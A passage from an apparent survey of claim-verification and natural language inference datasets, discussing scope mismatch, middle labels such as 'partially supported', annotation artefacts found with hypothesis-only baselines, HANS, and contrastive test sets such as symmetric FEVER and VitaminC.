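The claim and its evidence differed in scope in 44% of the pairs, and in about a quarter the claim was too broad. One claim is that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but its evidence covers only the survival of women with gynaecological cancer.

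The annotators labelled this claim supported, because SciFact-Open counts evidence for a special case as evidence for the whole claim. The table compares its rules with those that would apply if claims were about all cases:

| What the abstract does | SciFact-Open's label | Label if the claim means "in all cases" |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a special case of the claim | Supported | NEI |
| Supports a more general claim | NEI | Supported |
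| Refutes a special case of the claim | NEI | Refuted |
| Refutes a more general claim | Refuted | NEI |

The labels all differ. SciFact-Open's rules are logically correct if the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care means "in at least some cases", since evidence from one type of cancer is then enough. Most readers would take the claim to mean something stronger, though perhaps not that it holds for every illness.

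Wadden and colleagues attribute the rules to FEVER, whose guidelines describe a more specific claim as one that implies the original. This is true of claims about particular events, since anyone who visited London also visited the UK, but not of generalisations, since a drug that works for women with one disease may not work for patients in general.

These rules can also make an overstated claim look disputed. Another abstract found no marked difference in patient outcomes between teaching hospitals and others, so the dataset labels the claim about hospitals as both supported and refuted. Both findings could be true, since teaching hospitals could be better for gynaecological cancer but no better overall. Of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence, and Wadden and colleagues found that differences in scope were often the reason.

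Some other scientific datasets have no label between supported and refuted. *MultiVerS* (2021) compares SciFact with two collections of health claims, one of which, COVIDFact, has only supported and refuted claims. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) uses the same two labels for a far larger set of about 109,000 claims. Its builders created some of the refuted claims by changing the numbers in supported ones. The altered claims include overstatements that evidence can contradict, but a model trained on this dataset gets no examples of claims labelled as too strong for their evidence.

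### Grading causal strength in press releases

Studies of science news have measured claim strength directly. Sumner and colleagues (2014) and Bratton and colleagues (2019) had experts compare health research papers with their press releases and grade how strongly each text linked one thing to another, from no mention of a relationship to a plain statement of cause. Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned this material into a test for language models and reduced the grades to four.

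The migraine claims fit this scale as follows. A later paper, *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022), gives the sample wordings:

| Grade | Type of statement | Sample wording | Claim about the migraine drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relationship | | The drug doesn't affect migraine attacks |
| 1 | Correlation | "X is associated with Y" | Taking the drug was associated with fewer attacks |
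| 2 | Conditional cause | "X might cause Y under circumstance Z" | The drug may reduce attacks |
| 3 | Cause | "X causes Y" | The drug reduces attacks, with or without "in all patients" |

Wright and Augenstein compared the grade of each press release's main conclusion with that of the paper's abstract. A higher grade for the press release counts as exaggeration and a lower one as downplaying. They started with 823 pairs, 462 of them from the 2014 study, and had 663 left after discarding those whose abstract was missing or wrong. Of the remaining press releases, 144 (22%) exaggerated the finding, 406 (61%) kept the same grade and 113 (17%) downplayed it.

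If these pairs had inference labels, with the abstract as the premise and the press release as the hypothesis, a faithful press release and one that downplays the finding could both be entailments. An exaggerated one would usually be neutral, as would a press release about another study. The grades distinguish downplaying from exaggeration, and show whether a correlation was turned into a possible cause or a definite one.

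They also miss some exaggeration. The scale has no grade above "cause", so a press release that added "in all patients" to a causal finding would count as faithful. So would one that repeated an exaggerated abstract, because press releases are compared with the abstract, not the study's data. A press release claiming no effect counts as downplaying a causal finding, although the two contradict each other.

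Models performed poorly on this task in 2021. A model trained in the usual way on 100 pairs had an F1 of 0.29, about what guessing would give. Wright and Augenstein raised this to 0.39 by turning the task into filling a blank. Given a scientist's claim and a reporter's claim, their model predicted a word to describe the reporter's, such as "preliminary" for downplaying or "mistaken" for exaggeration. Training the same model to grade the strength of single sentences as well, with 200 more examples, raised F1 to 0.47. This second improvement suggests that learning to judge a claim's strength without seeing any evidence helps a model recognise when one claim goes further than another.

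### What a middle label can mean

Several recent datasets and tools add a label or score between "supported" and "not supported". This middle value can mean that some parts of the claim are proved, that the whole claim has weak support, or that the evidence would support a weaker claim. The same claim can score differently under each meaning. For example, a trial may give little reason to believe that a drug works in all patients but fully support a weaker version of that claim.

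*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) includes a label for claims that are only partially supported. Its claims are sentences from Wikipedia, and its evidence is the web pages they cite. A language model split each sentence into about three smaller claims, and paid workers labelled these supported, partially supported or not supported. The whole sentence is supported if all its parts are supported, not supported if all are unsupported, and partially supported otherwise. FEVEROUS would label a sentence "not enough information" if the evidence supported one part and left another unsettled.

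In the development set, 55% of the sentences and 18% of the smaller claims were partially supported. These figures don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues had removed sentences that an inference model classified as fully supported. They point out that ordinary inference datasets would label both partially supported and unsupported claims neutral, which is of little use to someone checking a fact.

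When a smaller claim was partially supported, the workers also marked the words that lacked support, about a quarter of the words in these claims. They could mark a phrase like "in all patients", but they couldn't mark a missing word. If "The drug reduces migraine attacks" is too strong because it lacks "may", a worker would have to mark "reduces", which wouldn't show whether the drug's effect was uncertain or the report never mentioned one.

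**A weaker claim would be supported.** *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) checks 800 claims by peer reviewers against the papers under review. It labels a claim "partially supported" when the reviewed paper supports "only a qualified or incomplete version" of it. For example, a reviewer might write that a method beats all the alternatives when the paper shows that it beats most of them. Both "The drug reduces migraine attacks in all patients" and "The drug reduces migraine attacks" would get this label. The category isn't limited to overstatement, because "incomplete" also covers claims with only one part proved.

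*Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) uses the label similarly, for "minor overstatements, missing nuances, or scope shifts". The paper's tool checks whether the works cited in a manuscript support its statements. The tool takes some account of claim strength by applying a more lenient standard to statements that contain hedges such as "suggests".

SciFact has no "partially supported" label, so Mocan and colleagues had to convert the tool's verdicts to compare them with the gold labels. Accuracy was 91% when partially supported claims counted as supported and 65% when they counted as NEI. This 26-point gap means that at least 26% of the claims had the label "supported" in SciFact but the verdict "partially supported" from the tool. On Citation-Integrity, a dataset of biomedical citations, the gap was 40 points.

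These results fit the example of weight-loss surgery and suggest that SciFact's annotators often accepted claims that went slightly beyond the evidence. But the tool was probably too strict in some cases. In a test on eight manuscripts, it labeled 25 of 118 claims partially supported when the human annotator considered them supported.

**The whole claim is weakly supported.** *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts an "implied" label between entailment and neutral. The label covers abductive support, where a statement plausibly explains what came before but doesn't follow from it. For example, if patients who took a drug had fewer migraine attacks, "The drug reduces migraine attacks" would explain why. Adding "in all patients" explains nothing more, so that claim would probably still be neutral.

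Kohli and colleagues use the label to check whether each step in a language model's reasoning follows from earlier steps. A step that is only implied can still count as supported if the earlier steps are close enough and also supported. This standard is closer to the first RTE challenge's "most likely true" than to the strict standard of later datasets.

They tested the method on 305 steps from 40 medical cases. Two physicians had labelled each step correct, incorrect, inconclusive or partially true. Only "correct" steps counted as trustworthy, because a partially true statement can mislead a doctor. The method itself, however, accepts some weakly supported steps.

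### A scale from −1 to 1

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) replaced labels with a score from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported). They split 1,485 articles about people into small claims. They compared about 49,000 claims from the articles' introductions with the rest of the same article, and about 99,000 others with the sources the articles cite. GPT-4o-mini gave nearly all the scores, after a trial in which people scored 160 claims.

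Evidence that has no bearing on a claim clearly scores 0 on this scale, whereas it has no obvious place in a rating of how probable the claim is. The meaning of 0.5 is less clear. Splitting the sentences should leave few claims with one proved part and one unproved part, so 0.5 probably means that a claim is either weakly supported or somewhat overstated, but the score doesn't show which.

The meaning of a claim's score matters when scores are combined. To estimate how well a whole sentence is supported, Walden and colleagues tried both the average and the product of its claims' scores. If one claim scores 1 and another scores 0, the average is 0.5 and the product is 0. If both score 0.5, the average is the same but the product is 0.25. An average of 0.5 can therefore mean that half of a sentence's claims are proved or that none are.

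In practice, most scores were close to 0 or 1. In the development set, 19.3% of claims from introductions and 26.5% of other claims scored 0 or below. Many of the unsupported claims from introductions gave dates or places of birth and death that appeared nowhere else in the article. These claims aren't overstated, and for them the scale works much like a pair of labels.

### How well people agree on the middle

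Two of the four schemes report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa:

| Scheme | Meaning of the middle value | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| WiCE, "partially supported" | Some parts or words are proved | Alpha of 0.62, with five workers per claim |
| Peerify, "partially supported" | A weaker or less complete claim would be supported | Kappa of about 0.96, with two annotators |
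| "Implied" | The whole claim is weakly supported | Models assign the label |
| Scale from −1 to 1 | Unclear, but probably weak support or overstatement | Alpha of 0.54, with two people per claim |

Peerify's figure is high for a task with four labels, but it doesn't show that "partially supported" has a clear boundary. The two annotators labelled 300 claims using detailed guidelines with examples. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues compared these labels with a set produced mostly by language models, and the two sets matched on 90.3% of the claims. Of the 29 disagreements, 20 involved "partially supported".

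The label also depends heavily on the evidence used. Each of the 800 claims has one label based on the authors' reply to the reviewer and another based on the paper itself. Two language models chose each label, and a person decided when they disagreed. The label was "partially supported" for 310 claims when based on the replies and for 93 when based on the papers. The two labels matched for 22% of the claims, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Authors may often concede part of a criticism in their reply when nothing in the paper would settle it.

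Models that check these claims also have trouble with the middle label. None of the five small models that Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested classified more than 38% of the 300 hand-labelled claims correctly. Always answering "partially supported" would have scored 36%.

### Rewriting the claim

For SciFact-Open, Wadden and colleagues also had annotators rewrite claims to match the scope of the evidence. A rewritten claim is more informative than any middle label because it shows what was wrong and gives readers a version they can use. It is harder to score because a claim can have several good corrections. For the trial, "The drug may reduce migraine attacks" and "Taking the drug was associated with fewer attacks" would both be acceptable. Writing a claim also takes longer than choosing a label, and the dataset has only 91 revisions.

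Correcting one type of overstatement can leave another. The annotators corrected the disease in the claim about teaching hospitals, which became "Teaching hospitals provide better gynecological cancer care than non-teaching hospitals." The new claim is still more certain than its evidence, because the abstract states only that teaching centres or regional cancer centres "may prolong survival" in these patients.

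## How labels leak from the wording of the claim

In several of the main datasets, readers can often tell whether the evidence supports a claim without seeing the evidence, which they shouldn't be able to do. For example, almost every SNLI hypothesis that contains the word "Nobody" is a contradiction, whatever its premise. This is an annotation artefact, a pattern that comes from how people wrote the data and makes it possible to predict the label without the intended reasoning.

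### Hiding the premise

To look for such patterns, researchers remove the premises from a dataset, train a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and test it on new hypotheses. An inference label describes how two texts relate, so this hypothesis-only baseline should do no better than always choosing the most frequent label unless the hypotheses alone help predict the labels.

Two teams reported in 2018 that a classifier given only the hypothesis does much better than always guessing the most common label, the majority baseline. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used a simple classifier based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% for familiar genres and 52.3% for unfamiliar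 ones, against majority baselines of about 35%.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural network on ten datasets. It beat the majority baseline on six of them, which make up all but the last row of this table:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
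| SNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% | 53% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% | 31% |
| SPR | Templates filled in from an older dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% | 61% |
| SciTail | Answers to science questions | 66.6% | 60.0% | 16% |
| JOCI | Computer programs | 62.6% | 57.3% | 13% |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% | 9% |
| SICK | Rules applied to captions | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0% |

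The last column makes datasets with different baselines easier to compare. It is the share of the distance between the majority baseline and a perfect score that the classifier covers:

gap closed = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For SNLI, this is (0.690 − 0.343) / (1 − 0.343) = 0.53. The classifier was as accurate as a program that was given about half of the labels and guessed the rest.

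High scores have different causes in different datasets. In FN+, a bad replacement often makes the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations", so the classifier could learn that ungrammatical sentences aren't entailed. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can judge from general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues don't consider using such knowledge strictly wrong, but a pair that people can label without the premise still doesn't test inference from the premise.

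A score at the baseline is weak evidence that a dataset has no artefacts. Poliak and colleagues found no improvement over the baseline on four datasets, including SICK. These were also the four smallest, with about 10,000 pairs or fewer, so the network may have had too few examples to learn from. Gururangan and colleagues mention earlier work in which negation and similar features strongly predicted SICK's labels.

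Artefacts don't make individual labels wrong. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from a caption about two dogs running through a field, but SNLI has too few hypotheses in which "outdoors" is false or uncertain.

### The easiest sentence to write

SNLI's workers developed shortcuts for writing true, possible and false captions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, calculated how often a word in a hypothesis goes with each label in SNLI's training data:

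| Label | Words, and how often they go with the label | Probable shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "outdoors" (79%), "instrument" (74%), "animal" (69%) | Replace a specific word with a general one |
| Neutral | "vacation" (91%), "winning" (90%), "favorite" (89%) | Add a plausible detail |
| Contradiction | "Nobody" (99.7%), "cats" (93%), "naked" (89%) | Deny the scene, or describe an incompatible one |

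To write a true caption, a worker could replace "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" or "beach" with "outdoors". Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and "man" or "woman" with "person".

A neutral hypothesis needs something that the premise doesn't settle, and inventing a motive is an easy way to add it. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and its neutral hypothesis adds that she does so "to help provide for her family". Such additions make neutral hypotheses longer. About half of SNLI's hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

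To write a false caption, workers could negate the premise or choose something that rules out most scenes. Sleeping people can't do most of the things people do in photographs, so "sleeping" is another strong sign of contradiction. "Naked" contradicts any description of clothing. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the frequent mentions of cats in false captions to the many photographs of dogs.

The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their sample captions for the two dogs mentioned "animals outdoors", puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets "sitting on a couch", which match the shortcuts for the three labels. But even the most revealing words are fairly rare, so the classifier reaches 67% by combining many small clues.

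### Do models use the clues?

Models that read both texts can still score higher when the hypothesis alone gives away the label. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. ESIM, which reads both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues chose the pairs differently and found a similar gap for RoBERTa, a stronger language model from 2019, which scored 98.9% on the easy pairs and 75.8% on the hard ones.

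These gaps suggest that models use the clues, but hard pairs may be hard for other reasons. For instance, wrong gold labels are probably more common among them. An "entailment" label on a hypothesis containing "Nobody" is more likely than usual to be a mistake.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tested this more directly by rewriting premises. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise that places her in a green field, but follows from one that places her on an ox in the Sahara. Srikanth and Rudinger made 300 such changes to SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly. RoBERTa gave the new label for 76% to 90% of the pairs in five of the six types of change, but for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. Perhaps RoBERTa had learned that a hypothesis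 with specific details is usually neutral, and still chose that label when the new premise confirmed the details.

A hypothesis-only baseline shows that a model could succeed without the premise, but it doesn't show that models given the premise ignore it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on clues in part of the input, depending on the task and data. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), RoBERTa received premises with no useful information and was still 23.3 percentage points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones. RoBERTa seems to normally use the premise but also be biased by the hypothesis.

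### Negation in FEVER

FEVER's claims also contain strong clues to their labels. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained the language model BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 33.3%. A leading system from the 2018 competition, which did use evidence, scored only eight points higher.

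To find the phrases responsible, Schuster and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), which measures how strongly a phrase *w* goes with a label *l*:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

The terms are:

- p(*l* | *w*), the share of the phrase's occurrences that are in claims with the label;
- p(*l*), the share of all phrases that are in claims with the label;
- p(*w*, *l*), the share of all phrases in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this label.

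The logarithm is zero if the label is as common in claims with the phrase as in claims overall, and positive if it is more common. Multiplying by p(*w*, *l*) gives more weight to frequent phrases. Without this factor, a phrase that occurred only once would look like a perfect clue, because all of its occurrences have the same label.

The two-word phrase with the highest LMI for "refuted" is "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although only about 20.5% of all claims are refuted. The ratio of these percentages is about 4.05, and its natural logarithm is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 0.001478. Dividing this by 1.40 gives a p(*w*, *l*) of about 0.00106, so roughly one in every 950 two-word phrases is "did not" in a refuted claim. "Refused to" is a slightly more reliable clue, at 87%, but its LMI is less than half as high because it is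 rarer.

The phrase "did not" predicts refutation equally well on new claims. In the training data, it multiplies the odds that a claim is refuted by about 19, from 0.26 to 4.9. A third of the development claims are refuted, so the odds there start at 0.5, and the same factor would raise them to 9.5, or a probability of 90%. Schuster and colleagues found exactly that share. A model that learns this clue in training will therefore score higher when researchers test it on FEVER.

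Negated claims tend to be labeled as refuted because the claim writers started from Wikipedia sentences. Their original claims were usually true according to Wikipedia, so negating them produced claims that Wikipedia refutes. If the writers had negated false claims just as often, "did not" would have been little help in predicting the label.

FEVER's interface flagged altered claims that contained "not", but writers seem to have found substitutes. Seven of the ten phrases with the highest LMI for "refuted" don't contain "not". They include "yet to", "failed to" and "unable to", and claims containing these three phrases are labelled "refuted" 88% to 90% of the time.

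The other labels have weaker clues. Of the claims containing "at least", 72% are supported, compared with 55% of all claims, probably because writers used the phrase to make true claims more general. The top phrase for NEI is "worked with", and 40% of the claims containing it are NEI, compared with about 25% of all claims. Schuster and colleagues estimate that revealing phrases could affect 34% of refuted claims, 33% of supported claims and 16% of NEI claims.

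### Wording or knowledge

A claim-only model might also succeed by using facts it has learned rather than cues in the claim's wording. For example, a model that has learned that *Stranger Things* is set in Hawkins could reject the claim that it is set in Bloomington without seeing any evidence.

Schuster and colleagues tried to separate knowledge of the world from patterns in FEVER's training claims by changing a model's word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. Pre-trained vectors come from a large collection of text and are similar for words that people use in similar ways, so they contain some information about the world, while random vectors contain none. A network given only the claim scored 54.1% with random vectors and 57.3% with pre-trained ones, so most of its advantage over the 33.3% baseline must have come from patterns in the training claims.

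The difference of 3.2 points may overstate the role of knowledge, because pre-trained vectors also help a model use the wording, for example by representing "declined to" and "refused to" as similar. BERT's higher score of 61.7% is harder to interpret, because its developers had trained it on Wikipedia, the source of the claims.

Large language models make the separation harder still. In *ContextClaim* (2026), GPT-4o labelled FEVER claims as supported or refuted with 88.70% accuracy from the claims alone. Adding a summary of relevant Wikipedia text raised this only to 89.34%. There are at least three possible explanations for the first figure:

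- GPT-4o knew many of the facts.
- It had read FEVER itself during training, including the labels.
- It guessed from the wording, since an encyclopedia seldom has reason to mention what someone "refused to" do.

Researchers can't repeat the random-vector experiment on a language model, because its knowledge of facts and its ability to read come from the same training. Replacing its word vectors would destroy both.

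A model's knowledge from training is useful to someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) studies how well models can check claims from memory on nine datasets. But in a test of whether a model can use evidence, this knowledge causes the same problem as an artefact in the claim's wording, because the model can get the label right without reading the evidence.

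### FEVEROUS's precautions

Aly and colleagues took several steps to avoid FEVER's artefacts when they built FEVEROUS. They balanced true and false first claims, required evidence for NEI claims, and measured throughout the annotation how strongly the words in the claims were associated with each verdict. They found no strong association.

When Aly and colleagues trained BERT on the claims alone, its accuracy was 0.58, compared with a majority baseline of 0.56. This closes about 5% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy, far less than the 43% for FEVER. They didn't test which of their precautions caused the difference.

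Weak clues can go undetected if we measure only accuracy and one label is more common than the others. Suppose a phrase raises the chance that a claim is refuted from 39% to 45%, but half of the claims with this phrase are supported. "Supported" is still the best guess, so a classifier that used the phrase perfectly would be no more accurate than one that always answered "supported".

One remaining pattern was that claims writers had made by altering an earlier claim tended to be refuted, probably because the most common alterations were negation and replacing one name with another. Aly and colleagues measured this association as 0.23 using normalised pointwise mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated things and 1 for things that always occur together. If a third of all claims were altered ones, a score of 0.23 would mean that about 57% of the altered claims were refuted, compared with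 39% of claims overall.

Aly and colleagues don't consider this a concern because they didn't release which claims were altered. A model could still exploit the pattern if it could recognise altered claims from their wording, but the claim-only score suggests that BERT mostly couldn't.

Later language models do better on FEVEROUS claims without evidence. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, without training the models on the dataset. The models scored 61% to 64% from the claims alone, when guessing would give 50%. With the annotators' evidence, they scored 76% to 82%. Aly and colleagues' result suggests that the wording reveals little about the label, so most of the models' advantage over guessing probably comes from knowledge. Bernardelle and colleagues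 warn that the models may also have seen the datasets in training, which is difficult to measure.

One newer dataset that fails this check is ClimateCheck, which pairs claims about climate change from social media with scientific abstracts. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that a model trained on the claims alone reached 61.8% accuracy on it. The two best systems from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored lower, even though they used evidence. On SciFact, by contrast, the better of these two systems scored 70%, while the claim-only models stayed below 47%.

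Usmanova and colleagues conclude that ClimateCheck's claims contain stronger clues to their labels. Poor evidence also contributed, because the systems searched 394,000 abstracts and rarely found the right ones. Some of the 61.8% may reflect an unequal mix of labels, since the study's simplest baseline guesses every label equally often.

### Words that both texts share

Hypothesis-only and claim-only tests can't detect artefacts in the relation between the two texts. Annotators can also easily write a true caption by deleting words from the premise, which creates one such artefact. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If each label were equally common, about 96% of hypotheses made up entirely of premise words would be entailments.

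McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", although both premises contain the same words. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis would have to give both pairs the same answer.

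McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, with 30,000 pairs made from templates. Half of the pairs are entailments and half are not. They cover three related shortcuts:

| A model answers "entailment" if the hypothesis... | Pair for which this is wrong | BERT's accuracy on such pairs |
|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 16% |
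| is an unbroken part of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 4% |
| is a complete clause or similar unit in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 16% |

BERT was trained on MultiNLI and scored about 84% on it. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment" but did very badly otherwise. It always answered "entailment" when the subject and object were swapped, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Three other models did about as badly or worse overall.

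The sentences are also harder for people than MultiNLI's. Paid workers were right 76% of the time and linguists 97%. But the workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so they evidently weren't using the same shortcuts.

Training on MultiNLI rarely penalizes these shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs in which the word-matching rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model can learn a second shortcut for negation to handle these pairs and still rely on word matching for the rest.

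When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, most of the models did very well on the test. BERT could therefore learn the distinction, but it hadn't learned it from MultiNLI. The models may partly have memorised the templates, since BERT still failed on some sentence types that the researchers had left out of the additional data.

Researchers continue to find such cues in larger models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists several that point to entailment, including high word overlap, a hypothesis much shorter than the premise, and a speculative word such as "might" in either text. The last cue makes some sense in the hypothesis, because a hedged claim needs less evidence. But "might" in the premise should make entailment less likely, so a model that treats it as a sign of entailment would tend to accept overstated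 claims.

*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models also rely on how common the words in each text are, and that training them on inference data increases this reliance.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models are much cheaper than paid workers, but they take similar shortcuts and repeat them more often. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to three language models and had them write new hypotheses for a third of its training premises. They then trained BERT on each set of hypotheses without the premises:

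| Writer of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Labels that the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as those in SNLI, but almost every label could be predicted from its hypothesis alone. Finding this problem requires looking for patterns across the whole dataset, because checking whether each label is correct doesn't reveal it.

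Much of GPT-4's score comes from repetition. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", it wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool". It used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a dataset with about 44,500 contradictions. Mistral repeated "sitting on a bench" most often. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that a simple classifier needed only ten words to label over 60% of any model's hypotheses correctly. With ten words from SNLI, it barely beat the majority baseline.

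The words that give away the label in the models' hypotheses also resemble those SNLI's workers used. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI correctly labeled 88% of GPT-4's hypotheses but only 72% of SNLI's own. In GPT-4's hypotheses, "person" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, "friends" and "enjoying" to neutral, and "sleeping" and "cat" to contradiction. Some clues came from the sample captions in the instructions, including "There" for entailment and, for Mistral, "couch" for contradiction.

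All three models date from 2023. Proebsting and Poliak used one set of instructions and chose not to filter the results, so newer models with more varied instructions might write less repetitive hypotheses. But a classifier trained on SNLI could guess labels from GPT-4's hypotheses even better than from SNLI's own, so testing a model on data from a different writer doesn't guarantee that its shortcuts will fail.

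## Tests and training methods that force use of the evidence

If a test contains the same claim twice, once with supporting evidence and once with refuting evidence, a model that reads only the claim must get one of the two wrong. Researchers have built several test sets on this principle since 2019. They have also changed training so that claims whose wording gives away the answer have less influence on the model.

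### One claim, two verdicts

Schuster and colleagues, who had found the clues in FEVER's claims, also built a symmetric test set. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that state the opposite. Crossing the two claims with the two pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" (original) | "He played for the Giants and no other team" (invented) |
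|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" (original) | Refuted | Supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" (new) | Supported | Refuted |

Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label. Even "did not", FEVER's main clue to refutation, appears equally often with both labels.

The set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original ones, and leaves out NEI. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Schuster and colleagues then tested three models trained on FEVER, including NSMN, the classifier from the system that won the 2018 competition. They compared accuracy on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims with accuracy on the new pairs, which are three of every four:

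| Model | FEVER development set | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

A model that ignored the evidence would probably do worse than guess on the new pairs, so even scores that look little better than guessing can show some use of the evidence. If such a model labels an original pair correctly from the wording of the claim, it will wrongly give the same label when the evidence changes. It will also give the same label to both pairs with the new claim and get one of them right, for a score of one out of three. Schuster and colleagues picked the 239 original pairs at random from those NSMN had labelled correctly. With 58.7% on the new pairs, NSMN must have used the evidence fairly often.

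This way of choosing pairs may also have made the fall larger. A model is more likely to be right when a claim's wording points to the correct label, so such clues are probably more common in the sample than in FEVER as a whole. In the crossed pairs, the same clues point to the wrong label. BERT was not used to select the pairs and its score fell even further, but it probably gets many of the same pairs right as NSMN, so the selection may have enlarged its fall too.

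Some of the new evidence is false. Johnson, for example, played for the Lakers, not the Giants. BERT may contradict the invented sentence because of facts it learned from Wikipedia, and the test can't distinguish this from reliance on wording. Facts also change, as with the claim Schuster and colleagues mention that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until July 2019.

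### Evidence before and after an edit

Wikipedia's revision history contains many such changes, so researchers can find contrasting evidence without inventing it. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) used this history to build the VitaminC dataset, which they introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. One edit raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The old sentence refutes the claim that there had been more than 400 cases, and the new sentence supports it.

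The researchers collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to find edits that seemed to alter a fact. Annotators examined 304,671 of the edited sentences and confirmed a factual change in 107,056. Where possible, writers then produced two claims for each edit, one that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. If the other sentence didn't contradict a claim, they labelled that pair NEI. They avoided copying exact figures from the evidence so that a model couldn't find the supported pairs by matching numbers.

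This produced 325,724 pairs. Another 163,180 come from FEVER claims with invented evidence, written the same way as in the symmetric test, bringing the total to 488,904.

The table shows how the added data affected ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT:

| Test | Trained on FEVER | Trained on FEVER and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the evidence does | 56% | 86% |
| Accuracy on real Wikipedia edits | 54.8% | 86.3% |
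| Accuracy on symmetric FEVER | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy on FEVER | 95.1% | 94.2% |

The gain came with a loss of less than a point on FEVER itself. The improvement on symmetric FEVER is less impressive than it looks, because a third of VitaminC was built the same way as that test. ALBERT also scored 81% on symmetric FEVER without training on VitaminC, far more than BERT had in 2019. Changing the model may therefore have removed some of the earlier weakness, although the two studies may not have run the test in the same way.

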